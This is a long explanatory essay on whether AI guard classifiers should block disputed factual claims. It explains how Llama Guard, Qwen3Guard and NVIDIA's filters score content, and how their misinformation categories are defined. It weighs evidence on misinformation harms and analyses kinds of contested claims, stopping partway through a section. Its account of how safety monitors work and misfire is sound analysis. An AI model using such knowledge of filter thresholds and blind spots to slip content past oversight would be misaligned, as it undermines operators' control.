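# Should automated safety filters rule on disputed facts?

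## What a safety filter is and when it judges facts

Companies that offer AI chatbots often run a second, smaller model, called a guard classifier, alongside the chatbot. It labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe under a written list of categories, such as violence, fraud or self-harm. A safety filter is the guard classifier together with the action its label triggers. The operator may block the content or flag it by showing it with a warning, some context or a link to evidence.

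Most categories on these lists concern what a text could help somebody do or whom it could hurt, but a few concern whether the text is true. A filter with such a category can withhold a statement because a model has scored it as false, even when the statement is a contested claim, one on which informed people disagree or which the evidence does not yet settle. Whether operators should allow that depends partly on how filters work and how many judge facts. Fewer do than one might guess, and the makers of those that do are often vague about it.

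### One question, two filters

Meta released the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 in April 2025 and has published its whole prompt template, so we can follow a question through it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I still register to vote on election day?" Before the question reaches the chatbot, the operator's software inserts it into the template. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the template contains a short task description, the list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier then writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if the message is unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line, such as S13 for elections.

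That one word is based on a probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the previous version, the company explains that it uses the probability of the verdict's first token as a score for how likely the content is to be unsafe. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter acts on anything that scores above it. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the question about registration scores 0.03 (both numbers are invented), the filter lets the question through.

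The chatbot answers that the user can register on the day and should bring proof of address. The software then runs the classifier again, with both the question and the answer in the template, because the question gives context for the answer. This time the score is 0.64 and the code is S13. A blocking filter replaces the answer with a stock apology, while a flagging filter shows it with a link to the state's election office. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.7, the user would have seen the answer with no sign that it had been scored.

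Operators can run the filter on the question, the answer or both. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces the text of Meta's model card, describes the trade-off. Filtering the input catches unsafe content early, while filtering the output gives the chatbot a chance to answer an unsafe question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

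The choice matters a good deal for false claims, because someone who asks whether a rumour is true usually has to repeat it. An input filter that blocks the question also keeps that person from getting a correction.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is acceptable content that the classifier marks as a violation. Where the category is misinformation, that usually means a true or reasonable claim. A false negative is a violation that the classifier lets through. Here is an invented day's work, in which an operator screens 10,000 answers and 100 of them really break the policy:

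| | Real violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alarm | 80 | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| Classifier lets it through | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real violations, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so about six of every seven alarms are mistakes. Precision is this low mainly because the base rate, the share of screened content that is a violation, is only 1%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were violations, the same classifier would catch 800 and wrongly mark 450, for a precision of 64%.

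Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranks guard classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. It also reports specificity, the share of safe content that a classifier allows, which is 95% for the invented classifier in the table. The invented classifier is not unfairly weak compared with real ones. A copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face lists a recall of 69% in English for Llama Guard 4 and a false positive rate of 11%, meaning it marked 11% of the acceptable answers in Meta's test as unsafe.

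Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more violations but also block more acceptable answers, and raising it has the opposite effect.

The table also depends on somebody being able to sort the 10,000 answers into its two columns. People can mostly do this for bomb recipes. For a contested claim, whoever labels the test set has to rule on the dispute before anyone can measure the classifier, so a perfect score means only that the classifier agrees with the labeller.

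### Topic, agreement with a document, and truth

Guard classifiers do several jobs that look much the same from outside, and only one of them involves ruling on a fact.

Recognising that a text is about vaccines requires no view on vaccines. A health ministry's leaflet and a post about microchips in syringes are both about vaccines, and the vocabulary gives both of them away. A lot of ordinary safety screening is closer to this than to fact-checking. A classifier may have to decide whether a passage is erotic, or demeans an ethnic group, or explains how to make nerve gas. These decisions can be hard, but they rarely turn on whether the passage is true. (A recipe for nerve gas is, if anything, worse when it is correct.)

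A groundedness check tests whether an answer agrees with documents that the operator has supplied. Suppose a clinic gives its chatbot a leaflet that recommends two doses four weeks apart. The check will pass an answer of "four weeks" and fail "eight weeks", even if the health authorities moved to eight weeks last month and nobody has replaced the leaflet. The check is useful, and it may be all a clinic with a good leaflet needs, but it only measures agreement with a text that somebody has already decided to trust.

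Of the three jobs, only deciding whether a claim is true is adjudication. The claim "This vaccine stops people from passing on the infection" has the same topic and tone whether it is true or false. If the classifier has no trusted document to check the claim against, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

The field's vocabulary makes these easy to confuse. *Taxonomy*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's library of guardrails, sorts them into nine categories by what they detect. It defines the "hallucination" category as whether output is grounded in the context provided, though the name, the usual word for a chatbot's inventions, suggests a test of truth. The page has categories for content safety, topical relevance and personal data detection, but not for truth. Operators can, however, bring their own criteria to an open-ended category called "general judge".

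A classifier can also end up doing a different job from the one intended. If most of the vaccine texts in its training data are labeled "misinformation", the easiest pattern for it to learn is that vaccine texts are unsafe. It would then block true statements about vaccines as well, and a test set without such statements would not reveal the problem.

### Which category lists call for a verdict on truth

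Two of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories explicitly depend on whether a claim is true. Defamation covers answers that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Elections covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how people vote. Election claims are easier to check, because an election office publishes most of the relevant facts. Defamation more often involves contested claims, and a common example is an accusation that a newspaper has printed and its target denies.

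A third category, "Specialized Advice", also depends on facts, though less obviously. In the model card that NVIDIA reproduces, it covers financial, medical and legal advice, which a classifier can recognise by topic. It also covers answers that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe", which nobody can identify without knowing what is dangerous. Meta's developer page omits this second part from its category description, so an operator who copies the template from there gets a narrower rule.

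The template gives the classifier the category list and the conversation but no step for looking anything up, so the word "verifiably" doesn't ensure that the defamation category covers only settled matters. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper on the safety of reasoning models, none of the Llama Guard models explains its judgements. The operator sees only "unsafe" and a category code such as "S13", and has to guess which statement the classifier took to be false.

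Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a misleadingly named category, "Politically Sensitive Topics", which covers deliberate falsehoods. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines it as knowingly inventing or passing on false information about government actions, history or public figures. The information must be "demonstrably untrue" and must risk deceiving the public or harming society. This is a fairly demanding standard on paper, but a classifier that reads a single message has little way of telling whether a falsehood was deliberate, and it must somehow be given a basis for judging what is "demonstrably" untrue.

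It got there largely through other models. The team had several versions of Qwen label the training data, combined their outputs by vote, and checked the resulting safety labels against a set that humans had annotated, where they reached an F1 above 0.9. That is good agreement over all the categories together. The figure does not separate out the political one, where one would most expect models from the same family to share their mistakes. (Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", but it marks disagreement over whether content is harmful and not over whether it is true.)

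NVIDIA's guard models, released under the names NemoGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard, have a category called "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built the underlying dataset of 34,248 samples. Twelve annotators sorted conversations into core categories and could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. The team later grouped these descriptions into nine finer categories, including "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". For the core categories, the published prompts include written rules about what a model should not do and what it can do. For example, a model can discuss historical violence but should not encourage violence. For the nine finer categories, the prompts give only the names.

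The template in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) likewise gives the classifier only the label "S19: Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". The label combines a topic (politics), a genre (conspiracy) and a verdict (misinformation), so when the model returns it, outsiders can't tell whether the text was flagged as false or merely as political.

Ghosh and colleagues defend short category labels. They trained versions of their classifier with full category descriptions and versions with only the category names, and the full descriptions did not consistently help. They guess that the base model has "enough world knowledge to understand the safety hazard from its topic". This seems right for violence or profanity. Relying on that knowledge makes less sense for misinformation, because knowing a claim's topic is not enough to tell whether it is true, and the model's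 world knowledge could itself be wrong.

WildGuard, an open moderation model from 2024, has two misinformation categories, "False or Misleading Information" and "Material Harm by Misinformation". In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 17 safety lists with 174 categories. For each of WildGuard's thirteen categories, they found a name and a count of examples but no published definition. The second misinformation category's name suggests a limit because it mentions material harm, but the first, read literally, would cover any wrong answer.

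Egal and Taskin wanted to know whether any list of categories has a place for a child who tells a chatbot about abuse. Their appendix quotes the category definitions they could find, so it also shows who claims to judge facts. The audit shows no misinformation category in OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Perspective API, Google's ShieldGemma, the safety filters on Google's Gemini, or MinorBench, a test of risks to children. Azure has four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and ShieldGemma also has four. The AILuminate list from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose work Meta drew on for Llama Guard, includes defamation but not elections.

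At the other end is KORA, a child-safety benchmark that counts as a risk any output that presents "inaccurate, unverifiable, or fabricated content as true or authoritative". "Unverifiable" covers many reasonable claims in history and medicine that currently can't be verified. KORA tests chatbots and doesn't block anything, so its broad definition does less damage than it would in a live product.

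The audit's entry for NVIDIA covers a list of fourteen categories that does not include the misinformation label. The evidence that this label has no rule is instead in NVIDIA's own publications.

### Meta's warning about its own categories

In the model card for Llama Guard 3, Meta writes that some categories "may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to be evaluated", and gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. The text that NVIDIA reproduces for Llama Guard 4 has the same warning almost word for word. Meta recommends "more complex systems" for operators who are highly concerned about these hazards and calls Llama Guard a good baseline for generic uses. The developer page with the prompt template omits the warning but refers readers to the model card.

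The warning stems from how Meta made the classifier. Engineers removed parts of Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model, and trained the rest to label content. They did no additional pre-training, the stage at which a model picks up most of its general knowledge. Llama Guard 4 therefore gets most of its information about the world from Scout, and that information ends at Scout's knowledge cutoff, the date of its latest training data. OpenRouter (2025), a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the cutoff as August 2024.

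Suppose the user who asked about registering on election day lives in a state that first allowed it in 2025. The chatbot, which can search the web, answers correctly. The classifier cannot search and has only the old rule in its weights, so it scores the answer as false. The operator has then blocked a true statement about how to vote under a category meant to protect voters from false ones. Elections were supposed to be the easy case because an official source settles the matter. A contested claim may have no such source, so the more complex systems that Meta recommends would help less.

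### Guard models since 2025

Newer guard classifiers have moved in two directions. One is to drop the fixed list. With Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents, the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question in plain language, for example whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. The model produces a raw value for "yes" and another for "no", here written *y* and *n*, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

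score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

If "yes" comes out one unit higher than "no", the score is about 0.73, and the operator can set a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard likewise takes its policies at the time of use, and *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes tests in which OpenAI gave it several policies at once. NVIDIA's newer model accepts categories it was not trained on, and *TRACE* reports that YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, does too. *TRACE* lists Llama Guard 4 among the models without custom categories, but this seems to conflict with Meta's documentation, which allows operators to rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt.

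With such a model, whether the filter judges facts depends on the operator's question. "Is this text about vaccines?" only requires the model to recognize a topic, while "Does this text make a false claim about vaccines?" requires it to decide whether a claim is false. The model will return a confident-looking decimal for either question. Mistral argues, reasonably, that no single set of categories is correct for every product. But a published list at least lets outsiders see that a company has a misinformation category, whereas they can't see a question in an operator's private settings.

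Developers can also add categories for false claims. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two categories recently added to a guardrail that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains as new threats appear. One of them, "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", covers false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The published example is a question that assumes Chongqing is a South Korean municipality and asks whether the hot pot there now uses Korean chili paste. The harmless example paired with it mentions mineral water from Qingdao at an exhibition in South Africa. The team gave the harmless examples the same topic and flat phrasing as the harmful ones so that the classifier could not rely on topic alone, which leaves it to judge little besides whether the claim is true.

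Chongqing's location is undisputed, but two governments claim many other territories, and the published description makes no exception for those. Ming and colleagues write that Sangfor's harm categories reflect the compliance requirements of the jurisdiction where the product runs, so the filter would presumably judge claims about a disputed border by the position of that jurisdiction's government.

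The other addition, "physical-harm misinformation", covers confident safety advice that is dangerous. In the harmful example, the writer tells people with a gas leak to switch on the exhaust fan at once, which can ignite the gas. In the harmless one, the writer tells them to open the windows, leave and call the authorities. Both describe the same emergency in the same tone, so a filter that could not tell true from false would have to pass both or block both.

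## The argument for blocking false claims

Few people would object to a filter that stops a chatbot from telling someone with a gas leak to switch on the exhaust fan. The filter has ruled on a fact, but the advice could kill, and no informed person defends it. People who want filters to block false claims more generally can build on cases like this. At its strongest, their argument has six premises:

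1. Some false claims do serious harm, and blocking them prevents part of it.
2. It is possible to tell these claims from true ones at the time of judgement, without waiting for later evidence.
3. A filter can do this with a tolerable amount of error.
4. The filter's operator is entitled to make the decision.
5. Wrongful blocks cost less than the harm that blocking prevents, and the operator can put them right.
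6. No gentler measure, such as a warning label, works as well.

If all six are true, an operator should block claims its filter judges false, even where some informed people disagree. Defenders can add that a chatbot's answers are the operator's own product, so the operator is also making a decision when it lets a false one through.

The argument doesn't need a filter that never errs, because premise 5 allows for mistakes. Write *P* for the filter's precision, *h* for the harm that an average correct block prevents, and *c* for the cost of an average wrongful block. Blocking does more good than harm when

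*P* × *h* > (1 − *P*) × *c*

At the hypothetical classifier's precision of 14%, blocking does more good than harm only if a correct block prevents more than six times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. Blocking deadly advice about gas leaks probably meets that threshold, since a wrongful block mostly just annoys the reader. It is much harder to tell whether blocking a claim about a drug's side effects does, because the blocked answer might have protected somebody.

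Even perfect accuracy would not be enough to justify blocking false claims. The filter's operator might still lack the standing to decide for other people, which is the subject of premise 4. There would also be no reason to hide a claim if labeling it prevented as much harm.

The argument depends on premise 1, which people tend to treat as obvious. That premise combines two claims, that falsehoods do serious harm and that blocking them reduces the harm. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker than the evidence for the first.

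### Methanol in Iran

In early 2020 thousands of Iranians drank methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. *Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani et al., 2020) reports 5,876 hospital admissions and 800 registered deaths between February 23 and May 2. The second-largest methanol outbreak on record, in Libya in 2013, affected 1,066 people. The paper describes the Iranian outbreak as "seemingly triggered by false claims" that drinking alcohol or disinfectant could prevent or treat COVID-19.

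But the same letter admits that its data do not show how many people drank for recreation and how many to ward off the virus. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* (Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) used better records. Thirteen toxicology centres filled out a questionnaire for each patient that included the reason for drinking. Of 795 adults, 653 (82.1%) had drunk for recreation, 28 by accident, and only 25 (3.1%) to prevent or cure COVID-19. The centres could not determine the reason for the other 89.

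Even if all 89 had been trying to ward off the virus, the share would be about 14%. Applying these shares to the 800 deaths gives a range of roughly 25 to 115. The estimate is crude because the centres covered only 11 of Iran's 31 provinces and the researchers did not draw a random sample. Patients may also have lied about their reasons. But alcohol is illegal for most Iranians, so they would probably hide recreational drinking rather than invent it.

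The rumour could have killed recreational drinkers indirectly, by driving up demand for alcohol. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* describes how sanitiser ran short, people turned to ethanol as a disinfectant, and profiteers sold disguised methanol as ethanol. Much of that demand, however, came from people following correct advice. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were recommending alcohol-based hand sanitiser. Iran also had methanol outbreaks before the pandemic, including one in 2018 with 768 patients and 96 deaths, so bootleg alcohol could poison people without a rumour about COVID-19.

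Twenty-five people in one sample ended up in hospital because they believed something false, and the national number must be higher. These cases show that false claims can do serious physical harm. They don't show much about contested claims, because no informed person thought that drinking hand sanitiser would cure an infection.

### Flagged falsehoods and accurate headlines

Vaccines are a more useful case, since the posts that put people off them ranged from made-up claims about microchips to accurate news. In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) estimate that antivaccine content on Twitter led about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021, resulting in at least 29,000 extra cases and 430 extra deaths. They fitted a model of infection and vaccine hesitancy to county records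 and to tweets whose location they could identify, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about cause and effect. An antivaccine tweet can also contain no false statements, and a filter that judges truth would then have no grounds for blocking it.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand separated falsehoods from other discouraging content. They reasoned that a post can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades them, so they measured persuasion in experiments and took exposure from Facebook's data.

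VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after, participants said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot between items, and not every false item had one.

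The second experiment used 90 widely shared articles and 10,122 participants, and separate raters scored the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. False headlines tended to have worse effects, but falsity made no statistically significant difference once the researchers accounted for the suggestion of harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

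The team then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. For each group of links, the calculation is roughly

effect per user = views × effect per view ÷ number of users

According to *Study*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation drew 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views in the data. Facebook had about 233 million US users at the time, so that is about 0.04 views per user. Multiplying by the 1.5 points from the first experiment gives a loss of about 0.06 points per user, close to the 0.05 points from the researchers' item-by-item predictions. For unflagged links that raised doubts about the vaccine, the loss was 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

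One *Chicago Tribune* headline drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that the CDC was investigating. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) notes, the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was probably to blame, and most people on social media never click through.

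These results count against premise 1. A perfect filter for the flagged falsehoods would have recovered only about 2% of the total loss. To recover much of the rest, Facebook would have had to suppress stories like the *Tribune*'s, whose individual statements were true. The six premises don't support suppressing such stories, which would need a separate argument for blocking discouraging content.

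Defenders of blocking can reasonably reply that Facebook was already pushing flagged links down in users' feeds, so the low number of views may partly show that moderation worked. At the same effect per view, flagged links would have needed about 400 million views to do as much damage as the unflagged ones. That is about seven stories as popular as the *Tribune*'s, which seems possible for a compelling conspiracy theory on a platform that didn't intervene. The study can't show how many views the flagged links would have drawn if Facebook hadn't pushed them down. It also left out videos, photos and text posts without links, where the mix of true and false may have differed.

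The outcome in the experiments was also what people said they intended to do, minutes after reading a headline. An exploratory estimate in the paper converts the drop in intentions into as many as 3 million fewer vaccinated Americans, nearly all of them because of the unflagged links.

### What Facebook's removals achieved

In addition to demoting posts, Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that kept posting them. In February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. Platforms later reversed some of their pandemic-era removal policies, but this one was in place long enough for researchers to look for an effect.

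Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, collected posts from 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines, and counted engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions). They projected trends from a year of data before the removals and compared the projections with what happened up to February 2022. They used provaccine pages and groups as a comparison, in case something other than the policy had changed activity everywhere. In the table, 1.00 means exactly on trend, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

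| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) |
| Antivaccine groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) |
| Provaccine pages | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) |
| Provaccine groups | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |

Antivaccine posts fell to half the expected number on pages and to a third in groups. Engagement did not clearly fall. In antivaccine groups it was a third above trend, though the rise was not statistically significant compared with provaccine groups. For antivaccine pages, the interval for engagement ranged from a drop of nearly three quarters to almost a doubling, so the policy might have worked quite well there without the study detecting it.

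Broniatowski and colleagues think the audience moved. Facebook lets users find the same material through pages, groups and their own feeds, so people who lost one source could easily reach another. A simulation fitted the data best when removals shifted demand to the surviving pages and groups instead of reducing it. Links to less moderated platforms such as Rumble, BitChute and Gab became about three times as common. The content left on the antivaccine pages also got worse in some respects, with a larger share of posts alleging severe reactions to the COVID-19 vaccines. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that page administrators favoured claims that Facebook's rules did not yet cover. The same could happen with any filter that relies on a fixed set of facts.

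Later work on Twitter suggests the same. For *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets after Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation, but the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities grew from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022. The vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol happened around the same time as the new rules, so the researchers do not claim that the rules caused the rise. They also cite an earlier study by McCabe and colleagues, who found some evidence that misinformation on Twitter fell after the company removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021.

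Shutting down a whole platform can also send its users elsewhere. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler that same month, Parler's users turned to similar sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* reports that total activity on fringe platforms was higher during the shutdown than before it. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* reviews conflicting results on whether banning accounts works and reports no consensus among researchers.

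The main weakness of the Facebook study as evidence on premise 1 is that it covers members of antivaccine groups, who have usually gone looking for antivaccine content and will look again if it disappears. Removal might do more for people who would otherwise come across a false post by accident, in a cooking group or on a cousin's profile. The study did not measure those readers, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that removing posts does little to stop people who want to find them.

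### One model, many private answers

Chatbots lack most of the features that seem to have made Facebook's removals fail. A chatbot conversation has no surviving groups to move to and no feed that promotes popular posts. Someone who asks about a drug dose usually wants to know the right dose rather than to reach an audience. If a filter blocks a false answer, the user may try another chatbot or run an open model without a filter, but many people won't bother. So blocking an answer probably prevents a larger share of its potential exposure than removing a post does.

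However, a private answer normally reaches one person, while a post can reach 50 million. The reasoning of Allen and her co-authors therefore implies that the harm from any single answer is tiny.

The defender's best response is that many people get their answers from the same model. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which about a third of American adults said they used AI for health information or advice. Suppose that 200,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can combine two common medicines, and 5% of them wrongly get a yes (both numbers are invented). Then 10,000 people get dangerous advice, and none of them can see that the others got it too. A false public post at least attracts critical replies, and sometimes a fact-checker.

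DeVerna and colleagues regard this invisibility as a defining risk of AI-generated health information. They describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT gave him a false answer or a true one about some use of bromide other than eating it. It is therefore unclear whether a filter for false claims would have helped.

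The same invisibility makes it hard to measure the harm false answers do. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of risks to individual users, cites a survey in which 10% of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them, while 70% called it helpful. The results depend on users recognising the harm and its cause, and they don't establish that the guidance was false.

Most other studies measure the quality of answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 responses from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They rated between 5% and 13% of the responses as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models have since replaced all four. The study didn't follow any patients, so it didn't measure how often unsafe advice actually hurt someone.

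Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to real use. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

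False statements seem to have caused only part of this. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by leaving out important details. The models often listed several possible conditions, and users had trouble picking the right one. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Resting in a dark room is reasonable advice for a migraine, so a filter that checks whether statements are true might well allow it. The filter would have to detect that the advice was wrong for this patient, which is closer to diagnosis than to fact-checking.

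There is therefore good reason to think that chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers, but much less evidence on how many injuries result or how many a truth filter would prevent. The defender's point about scale also applies to the filter. If a guard classifier wrongly treats a true warning about a drug as false, it can withhold that warning from everyone who asks, and they will have no more public record to consult than the man with bromide poisoning did.

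## What makes a factual claim contested

Premise 2 of the argument for blocking is that somebody can tell a false claim from a true one without waiting for later evidence. Anybody who knows a little chemistry can do this for the claim about the gas leak and the exhaust fan. But specialists who have studied the origin of the COVID-19 virus for years still disagree about it. People use the word "disputed" for some very different situations.

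### Five cases

Experts and the public can disagree with each other or among themselves, and sometimes nobody has the evidence yet. Some claims also contain a judgement about values that no evidence could settle. This gives five cases:

1. Settled among experts and in public. A virus causes COVID-19. A few people deny this, but it isn't a live public question.
2. Settled among experts but disputed in public. Human activity is warming the planet. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, cite studies that put agreement on this at 97% or more. They also note that the public sometimes believes experts are divided when they are not.
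3. Disputed among experts. The COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident.
4. Undecided for lack of evidence. The rapper DMX took a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack in 2021. When the fact-checking site Snopes looked into this rumour that April, it could only rate it "Unproven".
5. A factual claim that hides a value judgement. The lockdowns were worth it.

The claims about the pandemic's origin and DMX's vaccination are contested, but the claim about global warming is not, no matter how loudly people argue about it. A guard classifier trained on public text may have trouble telling the difference, because that text contains plenty of argument about both warming and the pandemic's origin.

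Experts who disagree about the pandemic's origin have mostly seen the same evidence and weigh it differently. In the DMX case, informed people agreed that nobody outside his circle knew, and one phone call to the right relative could have settled the matter. The cases overlap, though, because many experts on the pandemic's origin also think that important evidence is still missing.

"The lockdowns were worth it" combines estimates of how many lives the lockdowns saved and how much schooling and income people lost with a view about whether the lives saved justify the losses. Two epidemiologists could agree on every number and still disagree about the sentence. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact’s Fact-Checks*, list fifteen kinds of sentence that they think nobody can meaningfully fact-check, including value claims, predictions and vague claims. They also recommend rating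 each factual part of a longer statement separately. A fact-checker could then rate the estimate of lives saved without ruling on whether the lockdowns were worth it.

More technical language can also contain implicit value judgments. "The vaccine is safe" means that its risks are small enough to accept, and what counts as small enough depends partly on what the vaccine is for and who is taking it.

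### Falsehoods, lies and misleading truths

These five cases describe the state of the evidence and of opinion, whereas "misinformation" and "disinformation" describe what is wrong with a statement. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses "misinformation" broadly, for false or misleading content that somebody presents as accurate, whatever their intentions. "Disinformation" usually means deliberate misinformation. A true statement can also be misleading, like the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination.

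When somebody sincerely says that the virus leaked from a laboratory, we can't know whether the claim is misinformation until we know where the virus came from. We can identify deception without knowing the origin. An official who privately considers a leak likely but announces that scientists have excluded it is deceiving the public, even if the virus turns out to have come from a market.

Researchers don't agree on the definition of misinformation either. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, found definitions ranging from "unambiguously false" to true but "misleading" to showing "evidence of manipulation". They complain that when a definition combines all of these, readers can't tell whether researchers called a claim misinformation because it was false or because they found it objectionable. An operator whose filter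 returns "S19: Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" has much the same problem.

### One virus, three sentences

A small change of wording can move a claim from one case to another, as with "the virus was engineered", "the virus leaked from a laboratory" and "a leak has not been ruled out".

"Engineered" means that somebody altered the virus. "Leaked" means only that it escaped, which could happen with a virus that researchers had collected from a bat and never altered. The sentence about ruling out a leak describes the evidence rather than what happened, so it can be true even if the virus came from a market.

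For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed 168 experts in 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists. On average, the experts put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. About one in five put the probability of an origin other than a natural one at 50% or more, and 51% thought major gaps remained in the research. Some specialists argue publicly for a leak. Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist, told a US Senate committee that the pandemic had emerged in the same place as the world's main centre of high-risk research on bat viruses related to SARS, and that this pointed strongly to a possible research accident.

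"The virus leaked from a laboratory" is a minority view in a real dispute among experts. The survey had no question about engineering, but an engineered virus would have had to come out of a laboratory, so a consistent expert can't think engineering more likely than all the unnatural origins together. The experts gave those origins an average probability of 23%. "A leak has not been ruled out" is a much safer claim, because three quarters of the experts left at least a 5% chance that the origin was not natural and would presumably accept it.

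Here is how a classifier might plausibly treat each sentence under three short category definitions:

| Sentence | "False information" | "False or misleading information" | "Misinformation/Conspiracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus was engineered | Caught if "unlikely" counts as "false" | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| The virus leaked from a laboratory | Caught if "unlikely" counts as "false" | Probably caught | Probably caught |
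| A leak has not been ruled out | Allowed | Perhaps caught, because it hints at a leak | Perhaps caught, because of the topic |

None of these definitions specifies how the classifier should treat a claim that is probably false, which is the most important guidance here. Qwen3Guard's stricter standard, "demonstrably untrue", arguably allows all three sentences, since nobody has demonstrated a natural origin. A one-line rule also leaves individual words open to dispute, as with Facebook's temporary ban on claims that the virus was "man-made".

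Writers can also exploit the wording. "Some scientists think the virus leaked" is true, so a filter that judged only truth would allow it, even from a writer who wanted readers to forget the word "some". If the filter instead blocked anything on the topic, it would stop that sentence but also any careful summary of the survey.

### When two fact-checkers rate the same claim

If people can't sort claims reliably, a classifier that learns from their labels will have trouble too. Researchers have compared the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

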